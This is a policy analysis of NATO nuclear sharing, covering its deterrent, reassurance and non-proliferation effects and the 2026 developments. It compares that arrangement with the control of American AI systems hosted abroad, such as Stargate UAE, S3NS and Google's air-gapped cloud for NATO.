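The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that several states criticised the American weapons in allied countries and the possibility of new sharing arrangements, and that several Western European governments "worked hard" to defend their policies as compatible with the letter of the treaty.

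The conference failed for other reasons. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, announced on the last day that there was no consensus on the final draft and did not put it forward for adoption. He said a paragraph on Iran was a very important cause. Under its wording, Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept this and also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

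Viet then sought a smaller agreement on improving the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after those of 2015 and 2022. The members therefore adopted no position on nuclear sharing, and they still disagree about whether Articles I and II permit it. The next conference is due in 2031.

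## What sharing reassured, what it withheld and what it cost hosts

NATO defends nuclear sharing largely by pointing to its effects. In its 2022 factsheet, it calls sharing the most visible expression of the American guarantee and credits it with deterring aggression and helping to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. These claims concern what attackers do, how safe hosts feel and whether hosts want their own bombs, and any one could be true while the others are false. For example, bombs at Kleine Brogel might reassure the Belgian government without changing Russia's plans.

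### Deterring an attack

American bombs on an ally's soil might deter an attacker because Americans guard them. An invasion would probably kill some of the guards, and a president would then find it hard to stay out of the war. The deployment also costs money and causes political trouble, which a president who didn't care about the ally would presumably avoid. Political scientists call this kind of signal a sunk cost, because the leader bears the expense and trouble whether or not the country later fights. They contrast it with hand-tying, such as signing a public defence treaty, which does leaders little harm unless they break their word.

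For *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser used declassified documents and other historical sources to list every publicly known deployment of nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000, 23 in all. They then tested whether host states were less likely to be attacked than other states, and found a statistically negligible difference. Having a nuclear-armed ally, however, was one of the best protections they found, and worked far better than an ordinary alliance. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), their summary for general readers, concluded that weapons kept offshore would protect allies just as well as bombs on their territory.

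This result is hard to interpret because nuclear states mostly sent bombs to allies they wanted to protect or to places from which they wanted to strike, and both tended to be near the enemy. Suppose front-line states faced a 10 per cent chance of attack without bombs, states further back faced 5 per cent, and hosting bombs halved the risk. If every front-line state hosted bombs and no other state did, hosts and non-hosts would both face a 5 per cent chance of attack. A simple comparison would find no effect, even though the bombs had prevented half the attacks on their hosts.

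Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing hosts with non-hosts that faced similar threats, but only to the extent that they can measure those threats. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the United States avoided countries where it expected to lose the weapons.

Europe's experience does little to separate these possibilities, because the Soviet Union never invaded a NATO member, whether or not it hosted American bombs, so there are no failures to compare. Most European hosts also had a large American garrison. Van Hooft treats those troops, who numbered in the thousands, as the main way the United States gave itself "skin in the game", and a munitions squadron adds few people to them. The statistical result is therefore fairly good evidence that the bombs had no large effect of their own, but it does little to rule out a small one.

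Many officials also doubt the military case for keeping the bombs in Europe. *Still a useful myth?* (Desmaele, 2025) cites research by Robert Bell in which current and former American and NATO officials did not think the bombs needed to be there "on purely military grounds". A former American nuclear official told Desmaele that a president would probably choose a missile from a submarine or silo over a fighter carrying a B61, because the fighter is riskier. If Russian planners think the same, the bombs add little to what already deters them.

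### Reassuring governments and voters

In 1958 Britain feared that the United States might not defend it in time and might drag it into a war. Both fears are common among allies of nuclear powers, and political scientists call them abandonment and entrapment. Betts observes that in Europe officials worried more about abandonment and the public more about entrapment, so the same deployment could reassure a defence ministry and alarm voters.

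Narang points out in a draft paper on the American nuclear umbrella that researchers can't observe a government's confidence directly. A government may sound worried because it wants more American troops, or calm because it fears offending Washington.

In a doctoral dissertation, Sorg used existing survey data and a survey experiment to study how foreign nuclear deployments affect public opinion in host states. Both nuclear weapons and conventional troops made citizens see less need for defence, but did not necessarily make them feel better protected. This fits poorly with the usual theory that allies spend less because the alliance leader's forces make them feel safe.

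The more definite benefit for governments seems to be status. Officials from Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands told researchers that the nuclear role gives their countries a privileged position in NATO, partly through an informal "Small Group" of states with a stake in nuclear operations. Desmaele is careful not to overstate the group's importance. Germany also meets the three nuclear powers in the Quad, and Italy joins those four in the "Big 5", so the Small Group probably matters most to Belgium and the Netherlands.

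Hosts have also used the role to excuse low defence spending. None of the five usual hosts met NATO's guideline of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence until 2024. Belgium's ambassador to NATO told his parliament in 2019 that his country made up for shortcomings elsewhere by taking on nuclear responsibilities, and a Dutch official said much the same to Bell. Desmaele calls this "nuclear deflection" and argues that it suits Washington too, because bombs are a cheaper way to calm allies than more troops. Her account explains well why the arrangement has lasted despite doubts about its military value. It may explain less in future, since NATO members agreed in June 2025 to spend 3.5 per cent on core defence by 2035, and hosts won't be able to excuse a gap of that size for long by providing a squadron of nuclear-capable jets.

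Knowing the plans may also reassure a host. A host whose pilots train for the mission, and whose officials discuss it in the Nuclear Planning Group, can see that the United States has at least prepared to use nuclear weapons in its defence. It would learn less from a speech, though the United States could still decide not to use the weapons.

Actual control of the weapons seems to have reassured hardly anyone. Around 1960, when West German pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs, West Germany had something close to a small nuclear force. Betts finds no sign that this eased European strategists' doubts about American promises, and explains that few people outside the armed forces knew about it. The later system, with its exercises and ministerial meetings, was far more visible, though it gave allies much less control.

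### Whether it prevented new nuclear states

An ally that trusts the guarantee has less reason to build its own bomb. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this statistically and found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on a state's territory reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. His case studies helped explain why some states with allies built the bomb anyway.

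Together with Fuhrmann and Sechser's findings, this suggests that the treaty deters the enemy while the bombs restrain the ally. That is possible, because the two have different concerns. An attacker considers whether the United States might fight at all, while an ally unsure of American support may want something on its soil that Washington would have to take the trouble to remove.

But Bleek and Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics with a case study of South Korea and found that guarantees themselves significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Desmaele describes the whole body of research as inconclusive and inconsistent. This is probably partly because very few states have ever tried to build a nuclear weapon, so moving a few cases from one category to another can change a result.

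Selection is a problem here as well. A government can refuse to host, and Reiter himself argues that a threatened state may turn down foreign nuclear weapons because it fears entrapment. The states that accepted American bombs may therefore have been those already most willing to depend on the United States. In that case, hosting would correlate with nuclear restraint even if the bombs did not cause it.

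But the bombs' effect could be larger than it looks if they went mainly to threatened states, which had more reason than most to want bombs of their own.

South Korea's experience suggests that hosting American nuclear weapons is not enough by itself to reassure an ally. The United States kept nuclear weapons there from 1958 to 1991. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in the country, and South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began to explore a nuclear capability. The Ford administration stopped the weapons research a few years later by combining pressure with a concession on joint military command. The withdrawal of soldiers seems to have mattered more to Seoul than the continued presence of the weapons.

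### West Germany

Defenders of sharing usually point to West Germany. It had the industry and scientists to build a bomb, and it had a Soviet army on its border. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but some of its leaders resented being asked to give up the option for good. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its industry. Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, called it a "new Versailles of cosmic dimensions", according to an article in American Affairs.

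The West German government had good reason to dislike depending completely on Washington, because NATO planned to use many of its short-range weapons on or near German soil. West German analysts pointed out that a weapon that seems "tactical" to people far away may be "strategic" to those living where it explodes.

Sharing gave West Germany nuclear-capable aircraft, trained crews and a part in planning. West Germany never built its own bomb, and Desmaele notes that scholars have generally given the American weapons a significant part of the credit for that, though this view is now more contested.

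The American locks of the 1960s did not lead West Germany to start a national nuclear programme. Instead, Bonn pushed for the Multilateral Force and, after that failed, settled for the Nuclear Planning Group. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that near-control of the bombs on alert aircraft had kept Bonn from building its own. West German leaders evidently wanted standing and a voice, or else they had concluded that a national bomb was out of reach.

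Betts thinks talk of shared weapons may have dampened European interest in national nuclear forces, but that other American pressures did more. An American Affairs article describes a US warning that it would have to reduce its role in European defence drastically unless it solved its balance-of-payments problem, and "Bonn took the hint." The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that American coercion had thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions, though his account was challenged in print the following year. Moscow was also hostile to those ambitions, and Betts lists West German interest in nuclear weapons among the causes of the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962.

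Nuclear sharing probably made it easier for West German governments to accept having no nuclear weapons of their own, which Washington would have insisted on anyway. That is a benefit to an alliance, but a smaller one than preventing a West German bomb would have been. An alliance leader with less power over its allies could not count on the same result.

### France

France built its own nuclear force even though it had an American guarantee and, for a time, American weapons on its soil. French governments started the programme before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. De Gaulle made the best-known argument for the force in 1961, when he told President Kennedy that he did not believe the United States would trade New York for Paris.

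De Gaulle doubted whether an American president would give the order to use nuclear weapons to defend Europe. Nuclear sharing leaves that order with the president, so no number of B61s at French bases would have resolved his doubt.

Betts thinks France and Britain wanted their own nuclear weapons mainly because they still saw themselves as great powers and sought the highest military status, whatever American policy was. Britain is the better example, since it built its own bomb while hosting American ones and cooperating closely with Washington.

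France also illustrates the selection problem in Reiter's statistics. De Gaulle refused to accept American weapons that France did not control because he already wanted an independent force. Desmaele notes that France had stopped hosting American weapons before it had its own. In a table of countries and dates, that order could suggest that losing the American weapons led France to build a bomb, but the wish for a French bomb explains their absence at least as well.

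### What the United States kept

The United States never formally allowed host countries to use the nuclear weapons independently. Allies came close to being able to do so under the alert arrangements of 1960, which fitted Eisenhower's aim of reducing American custody to a formality. They lost this near-independence when the United States introduced the coded locks.

The hosts also have no guarantee that the United States would use the bombs to defend them. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary". It does not mention nuclear weapons, so a US president could honour the treaty without using any.

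The rules on removal are less clear. Desmaele writes that changing the number of bombs requires agreement between the United States and the host. This is true by custom, and a host can ask the Americans to take the bombs away, but no host is publicly known to have a right to keep them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and it did. A host such as Belgium can reasonably infer that the bombs on its soil show what Washington thinks of it now, but commit Washington to little in ten years' time.

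Betts judges whether a form of sharing is "strategically serious or cosmetic" by whether it changes who can start or prevent a nuclear war. By that standard, the 1960 arrangement was serious and every one since has been cosmetic. He thinks cosmetic sharing can still help as a symbol, as long as allies' trust in the United States does not fall much further.

His test is good for wartime but perhaps too strict for peacetime. Governments have spent decades paying for the aircraft and defending the policy to their voters, which they probably would not have done if they thought the arrangement worthless. In return, they have received evidence of American interest and a place in the discussion. A host that mistakes these for a weapon it can rely on has been misled, but most host governments seem to understand the difference quite well.

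### What the hosts paid

The most serious drawback for hosts is the risk of attack. A base with nuclear bombs is an obvious early target, and Desmaele considers the European bases highly vulnerable even to Russia's conventional missiles. NATO has looked at dispersing the bombs in a crisis so that Russia would not know where they were. Russia could respond by aiming at more places, which would shift some of the danger from people near Volkel or Büchel to people near airfields that have never held a bomb. Cuba is the extreme example. In 1962, Soviet missiles meant to protect the island made it the centre of the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

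Hosting the weapons also costs countries money and causes them political trouble. The United States pays for the bombs, but hosts pay for the certified aircraft, the crews' training and the troops who guard the perimeter. A senior Belgian officer left out these expenses when he told the newspaper De Morgen in 2019 that the weapons cost his country nothing and gave it a seat with "the big boys".

Many voters in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have opposed the bombs for decades. Their governments have kept them, apparently because they expect replacing the nuclear role with much stronger conventional forces would be even less popular. Opposition softened in Germany and the Netherlands after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though nobody yet knows whether the change will last.

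Hosting also limits a country's diplomacy. A Dutch government with American nuclear bombs at Volkel can't easily support international efforts to declare nuclear weapons illegitimate. Desmaele counts this as a benefit to the alliance, because it ties several governments to nuclear deterrence and makes it harder for a future cabinet to change its mind. It is a drawback for voters who want the policy to change.

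### Canada, Greece and Britain leave

A host can end the arrangement, and Canada, Greece and Britain have done so without much harm. John Diefenbaker's government in Canada fell in February 1963 in a dispute over whether to accept American warheads, and his successor accepted them. The United States withdrew its weapons from Canada in two steps, in 1972 and 1984. It removed its bombs from Greece in 2001 and from Britain in about 2007.

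All three countries stayed in NATO under the American guarantee, and neither Canada nor Greece tried to build a bomb. Researchers have not shown that leaving nuclear sharing caused either country to spend more on conventional forces, so there is little support so far for the fear that a departing host must spend more on them.

These withdrawals fit Fuhrmann and Sechser's argument that the alliance itself deters attack and the bombs add little. But they were easy cases. Canada borders the United States, which would have to defend Canadian airspace for its own sake. The American bombs left Greece and Britain when hardly anyone in NATO expected a war with Russia, and Britain also had its own nuclear-armed submarines. Germany and Poland can learn little from these cases about what would follow if American bombs left central Europe during open hostility with Moscow.

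### More bombs and a second guarantor

By 2026 many allies openly doubted the American guarantee. Hoell (2026), writing for a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calls the result "a crisis of extended deterrence". Allies had long worried that the United States would not risk its own cities for theirs, and now they also doubted its political will. Hoell considers letting one or a few allies acquire nuclear weapons as one way out. *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?* (Desmaele and Cooper, 2026) lists the Trump administration's threats towards Greenland, a territory of NATO ally Denmark, among the causes of the new doubts.

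Allies have responded by asking for more American weapons and by looking for another protector, and several have done both.

Britain is moving back into nuclear sharing. The government announced in June 2025 that it would buy F-35As that can carry nuclear bombs, and American bombs may have returned to RAF Lakenheath the following month, although satellite images leave this in doubt. Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998 and has relied on submarine missiles since. The new jets would give it a smaller nuclear option, but only with American bombs and the American president's consent. The purchase suggests that the government doesn't expect the United States to abandon Europe, though a government that feared this might also buy the jets to give Washington a reason to stay.

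In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the United States was open to placing parts of its nuclear arsenal in new European countries. Poland and Lithuania then confirmed that they were discussing their part in nuclear deterrence, according to the Associated Press story *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (ABC News, 2026). Poland denied any plan to host bombs, which its deputy defence minister called "an extremely serious matter". In August the Süddeutsche Zeitung named Finland as a third possible host, according to BlackSeaNews (*НАТО рассматривает размещение ядерного оружия в Финляндии, Литве и Польше*).

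Moving bombs east would break with NATO's 1997 political assurance to Russia that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons in new member states. Artur Kacprzyk, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, told the Associated Press that Washington had repeatedly considered such a move too provocative. He suggested "nuclear sharing light", in which Poland would certify aircraft to carry American bombs stored elsewhere and act as a reserve if Russia destroyed German or Dutch jets. Poland would gain training and status, perhaps with somewhat less danger than if it hosted the bombs.

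These talks took place while the Trump administration was trying to reduce its conventional role in Europe, though a NATO official denied any connection. If the two are connected, the United States would be offering allies nuclear weapons while withdrawing troops, and the evidence on whether that works is mixed. Reiter found in a statistical analysis that foreign nuclear weapons restrain allies and foreign troops do not, which suggests the exchange could work, but South Korea's experience in the 1970s suggests the opposite.

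France offers a different kind of protection. President Emmanuel Macron introduced "forward deterrence" in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026 and announced that France would build more warheads, according to China Military Online's *How will France's nuclear expansion reshape Europe's security landscape?* (2026). In July, Höller reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (2026) that a French nuclear-capable Rafale had stayed temporarily at Nörvenich, a German air base near Cologne. By late October, ten European countries were working with France on a plan to deploy such jets, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026).

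The plan also includes new infrastructure, early-warning and intelligence links, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026) reports that British Typhoons escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear mission on 20 and 21 October.

| | American sharing | French forward deterrence |
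|---|---|---|
| Who would fly the weapons | Allied crews in some hosts, American crews in others | French crews |
| Where the weapons are in peacetime | Vaults in host countries | France |
| What partners contribute | Bases, certified aircraft, guards, escorts | Bases for visiting jets, escorts, early warning, intelligence |
| Who decides on use | The US president, after NATO consultation if time permits | The French president alone |

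On paper, France offers its partners less than the United States does. No German pilot would carry a French warhead, and France stays outside the Nuclear Planning Group. Yet Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, which all have American bombs, were among the countries that expressed interest in the French offer. They have not asked the Americans to leave, so they seem to value the American promise but no longer think it is safe to rely on it alone.

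That weakens the most practical lesson of the statistical research. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that a nuclear ally's promise of protection deters attack as well as stationing its bombs abroad does. But American presidents mostly stood by that promise in public during the period the study covers, so the data can't show how much a few bombs add when the promise is in doubt. The bombs may matter more then, because they are one of the few commitments that take a president some effort to undo, or less, because adversaries may not expect a president who has lost interest in the alliance to use them.

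The French guarantee has much the same weakness that de Gaulle saw in the American one. Desmaele and Cooper ask why it should be easier to believe that France would trade Paris for Tallinn. They would rather Europe invested in long-range conventional missiles, which non-nuclear allies could own and fire themselves. The Center for Security Studies, in *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), considers the French plan valuable but thinks it will succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns that poor coordination could create friction over bases and make allies more anxious about the United States.

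France's partners also have to consider who will be president. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) describes an effort to build the new arrangements faster than French politics can undo them. Macron cannot stand in the spring 2027 election, and his successor will inherit sole authority over the weapons and the power to recall the jets.

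## Who controls what in an AI system hosted abroad

The United States owns the bombs at Büchel, guards them and keeps the codes. An AI model in a foreign data centre, by contrast, depends on a power company, a builder, a chip supplier, a cloud operator and the company that trained it, and these often answer to different governments. Almost any of them can interrupt the service, but hardly any could keep it running without the others. Control of such a system therefore depends on who could stop it, who could keep it running alone, and who could see what people use it for.

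### What exists and what is only planned

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest outside the United States. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners described this division of work in their launch announcement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), but did not say who would hold the model weights or the encryption keys.

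*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was only then entering commissioning, the testing before normal service, so the best-known case of hosted AI was not yet in service.

Europe has working "sovereign clouds", which are data centres designed to keep customers' data under European control, but most of the American models planned for them are not yet available. S3NS, a French company, runs Google's cloud software on its own separate machines. The French defence group Thales owns most of S3NS, and Google is thought to own about 20 per cent (Patience, 2026, *S3NS & Sovereignty*). In December 2025 S3NS passed the French cybersecurity agency's strictest test for cloud providers, which has 276 requirements, including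 some on protection from foreign laws. It planned to add a catalogue of open AI models in the second half of 2026, and Google's closed model, Gemini, at an unspecified later date.

The other European projects are at a similar stage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a sovereign cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* lists the models that AWS was about to add that spring: its own Nova 2 Lite, and open-weight models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. None of these is an American company's leading closed model. OpenAI announced a service for German public bodies with Microsoft and the software company SAP, to launch in 2026 on 4,000 chips in Germany, but it seems not to have launched by early December. Ernicke's *Deutschland-Ausbau* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still campaigning in August for the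 company's own data centres in Germany.

Some governments and armed forces go further and buy systems with no connection to the supplier. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency signed a contract for Google's "air-gapped" cloud, which has no link to the internet or to Google. Google Cloud (2025) said NATO would use it for classified work at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which studies the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The centre is in Bydgoszcz, Poland, according to Breaking Defense. Google expected to install the system "in the coming months", but neither Google nor NATO appears to have announced that it is running.

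### Land, power and chips

A host's most obvious power is to cut off the electricity, as Turkish authorities did at Incirlik in 2016. A large AI site uses far too much power to run on backup generators for long. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the whole Abu Dhabi campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand. A project of that size needs the host government's active help every day. But control of the grid only lets the host stop the system, because running it also requires chips and a model.

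A data centre's building is worth fairly little compared with the computing equipment inside it. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) find that this equipment makes up the large majority of the cost of building a data centre. G42 can lock the doors at Stargate UAE, but OpenAI could then serve its customers from elsewhere if it had spare chips.

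Chips are the leader's strongest means of control, at least until they arrive. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips for Stargate UAE, and the US government decides whether to allow their export. Chips usually reach a site at the end of construction, so a host may spend two years on land, power lines and cooling before it knows for certain that the US will approve the export.

Delivering the chips shifts some control to the host state. A state that seized a B61 could not detonate it, but one that seized a hall of AI chips could probably get a good deal of use out of them. If it couldn't read the American model's weights, it could download and run an open-weight model instead. It would still need engineers who understood the machines, and it would get no spare parts. Data centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so the seized hardware would not stay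 useful for very long.

### Software, weights and two kinds of key

Cloud software allocates chips among users, checks logins and passes requests to the model. Whoever runs it can close an account in seconds, which makes it the easiest place to stop a hosted system. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle should have that power. The US government should also have it indirectly, because it can order American companies to cut off foreign users, as it did in June 2026.

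Google sells two arrangements in which it gives up this power. In Google Cloud Dedicated, which S3NS uses, a local partner runs Google's software. Google executives Gupta and Haridas write in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* that the partner can inspect updates, block them in exceptional circumstances and undo changes. If the connection to Google broke, the partner could keep operating for up to 12 months. They don't explain the limit, but it is probably due to the need for security fixes. The air-gapped version, which NATO bought, has no connection to Google, and Gupta and Haridas write that Google "cannot remotely access or shut down" a customer's work there.

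These are a vendor's claims about its own products. The claim about the air-gapped version is easy to believe, since a company cannot send a command to a machine that has no connection. Whether the claim about Dedicated is true depends on how well the partner understands the code it receives. S3NS may have the right to block a harmful update, but it must first find the problem in software that Google wrote.

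If OpenAI serves its models from Abu Dhabi, their weights will have to be there, at least while the models are running. The partners have not disclosed which models OpenAI will put there or whether copies will stay on the site.

Encryption keys cause some confusion because hosts and providers want them for opposite purposes. A host wants the keys to its own data so that the American provider cannot read it, while the provider wants the keys to the weights so that the host cannot copy them. When vendors advertise "customer-held keys", they mean the keys to the data. S3NS would change the keys to its system after a disconnection, which would shut Google out, but this does not show who could read a Gemini model stored inside. Google also offers confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, and describes this as protecting sensitive data against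 tampering and leaks. It is harder to say how well such methods could secure a model's weights, and the answer determines whether a host that possesses the weights also controls them.

### Staff, records and rules of use

AWS staffs its sovereign cloud entirely with EU residents, who can work only while they are physically in an EU country, according to Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck*. AWS also says the cloud can keep operating if it loses its outside connections, as reported in Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*. But AWS runs the service through German companies owned by the American parent. Critics question its legal independence for this reason, according to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)* (Wittig, 2026), a software developer's account of moving his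 products there.

Nuclear sharing has no close parallel to the conflicting obligations that staff running an AI system abroad could face. The American airmen who guard the bombs at Kleine Brogel clearly follow American orders. An engineer in Brandenburg is subject to German law but works for a company that a court in Seattle can reach. If the US government ordered the parent company to shut the service down and the German government ordered the engineer to keep it running, the outcome might depend on what the engineer decided to do.

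The records of what people ask a model may be more sensitive than the files they give it. A month of a defence ministry's questions would show a foreign intelligence service what the ministry was worried about. The US Cloud Act lets American authorities obtain data that American companies hold. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* raises this as a problem for the German service, which would run on Microsoft's technology. S3NS says it would reject such requests and that Google has no technical way into its system. AWS promises that its staff will not be able to view users' prompts or the model's answers.

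These protections make it harder for the provider to enforce its rules. AI companies forbid some uses of their models, such as help with building weapons, and they find violations mostly by monitoring use of the service. Google can put conditions in the contract for an air-gapped system, but it would learn of a breach only if someone at the site reported it. The American custodian beside an allied jet in 1960 was in a weak position too, but he could see for himself if the aircraft left.

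| | Stargate UAE | S3NS in France | Google's air-gapped cloud for NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | First buildings finished, testing begins | Cloud running, Gemini promised for later | Contract signed, not publicly confirmed as running |
| Land and power | UAE | France | Allied territory, probably Poland |
| Building | G42 | Site run by S3NS | Probably NATO |
| Chips | Nvidia, with US export approval | Nvidia chips in dedicated Google equipment | Google supplies the hardware |
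| Cloud software | OpenAI and Oracle | Google's code, run by S3NS | Google's code, run by NATO or a contractor |
| Model weights | OpenAI's, location not public | Open models first | On site, if NATO runs Gemini |
| Keys to the weights | Not public | Does not arise for open models | Not public |
| Updates | Presumably OpenAI and Oracle | Google sends them, S3NS can block them | Google supplies them, someone must bring them in |
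| Staff | OpenAI and Oracle as operators | S3NS only | NATO or a contractor |
| User records | Not public | Customers and S3NS | NATO |
| Rules of use | Terms not public | Contract, French and EU law | Contract not public |
| **Who could stop it** | UAE, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, US government | France or S3NS at once, Google only slowly | NATO or the host state |
| **Who could keep it running alone** | Probably nobody | S3NS, for up to 12 months | NATO, with an ageing model |
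| **Who could see its use** | Probably OpenAI and Oracle | S3NS, within limits | NATO |

Stargate UAE is the closest of the three to nuclear sharing, because American companies operate the valuable part while the host provides the site. But American soldiers guard the bombs, and nothing the partners have published suggests that they will guard the chips. NATO's arrangement with Google is close to the reverse of nuclear sharing, because NATO has the machine, the staff and the records, and Google has given up the ability to switch the machine off. Any remaining American lock would be in the hardware or the encryption.

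### Closed weights are already abroad

US companies almost certainly have closed, advanced models stored in other countries already. Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped systems in 2025, and its early customers included three Singaporean government technology agencies, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. An air-gapped system is cut off from outside networks, so the model's weights must be stored on site. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) also quotes the head of Samsung SDS, a South Korean technology company, on running Gemini locally for manufacturing.

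The way the product works strongly supports this inference, but no public list shows which Gemini versions are in which countries. Gupta and Haridas name the German armed forces and Britain's Ministry of Defence among organisations that have "selected" the air-gapped cloud. A ministry can select a product long before anyone installs it, and can use the cloud for storage and ordinary software without running Gemini.

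The models are also recent and capable. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on 30 October 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available in disconnected systems. When Google released it to the public in May, a Google manager called it "our most powerful model to date" in a post quoted in TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash AI model to all users*.

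### Why a local copy falls behind

A copy that gets no updates will answer questions in two years exactly as it does now. It will have no information about events after its training unless someone gives it documents. Its weaknesses will also stay the same, and people who want to trick it will have longer to find them.

Customers with disconnected systems already wait longer for new models. Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available for air-gapped systems more than five months after its public release. That is probably the longest anyone had to wait for this model, since some customers may have had a trial version sooner. Connected sovereign clouds can offer new services sooner. S3NS has to train staff and put each new Google service through security checks before making it available. This used to take about six months, and S3NS now expects it to take about one.

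Hardware adds to the delay. Google supplies the machines for its air-gapped cloud, and a later model may need more memory than a customer's machines have. The customer then has to buy new equipment, and the US government may have to approve its export.

How much the lag matters depends on the task. A two-year-old model can still translate documents or summarise reports well, but in cybersecurity a defender with an old model may face an attacker with a new one. NATO seems to want the newest systems for that work. In November 2026 OpenAI gave the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026).

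Updates therefore give the leader a slow form of control even where it can't shut a model off. The US government can't stop NATO from running the version of Gemini it already has, but the government or Google could refuse to supply the next one. This is gentler than withholding a bomb, and the host would have months to adjust. It is also much less useful to the leader in a crisis, since a host that is misusing a model this week won't care much about missing an upgrade months later.

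### Why the United States offers it

Companies build abroad largely because they can't get enough electricity at home soon enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and compared ten countries. They estimate that a one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the price of electricity would cost about $441 million. On their figures, a company should be willing to pay twice the American price for power if it can start a year sooner.

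| Country | Estimated months from project approval to running chips |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates are rough, and individual projects vary a lot. The Emirati figure also leaves out the effects of the war with Iran. But the table helps explain why OpenAI has buildings in Abu Dhabi and was still looking for sites in Germany.

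The US government has its own reasons, the most obvious of which is market share. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government helps them with financing and diplomacy. A country that buys the whole package will find it expensive to switch to Chinese suppliers later.

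In return for advanced American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The United States thus got both money and a political commitment from the deal. NATO's nuclear hosts have paid for aircraft and perimeter guards, but the United States did not ask Belgium, for example, to invest in American bomb factories.

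Some customers would never use an American model over the internet, because their own rules forbid sending classified or personal data abroad. Google can sell to them only by putting the model where the data is. It probably built its air-gapped cloud more to reach these customers than to serve any US government strategy.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting data centres will help decide how AI is used, so they would prefer the United States to build with other democracies. In 2025 the United States had around three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing power, and the EU had less than 5 per cent. If speed alone decides where companies build next, the UAE will host data centres despite having no mutual defence treaty with the United States, while many treaty allies will be customers at best.

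### What the host gets that API access does not give

A country that uses a model over the network can complain or stop paying, but if the provider closes its account, the country controls none of the equipment the model runs on. A host country has a data center full of expensive equipment within reach of its police and courts. Its judges can order the operator to preserve records, and its inspectors can enter the building.

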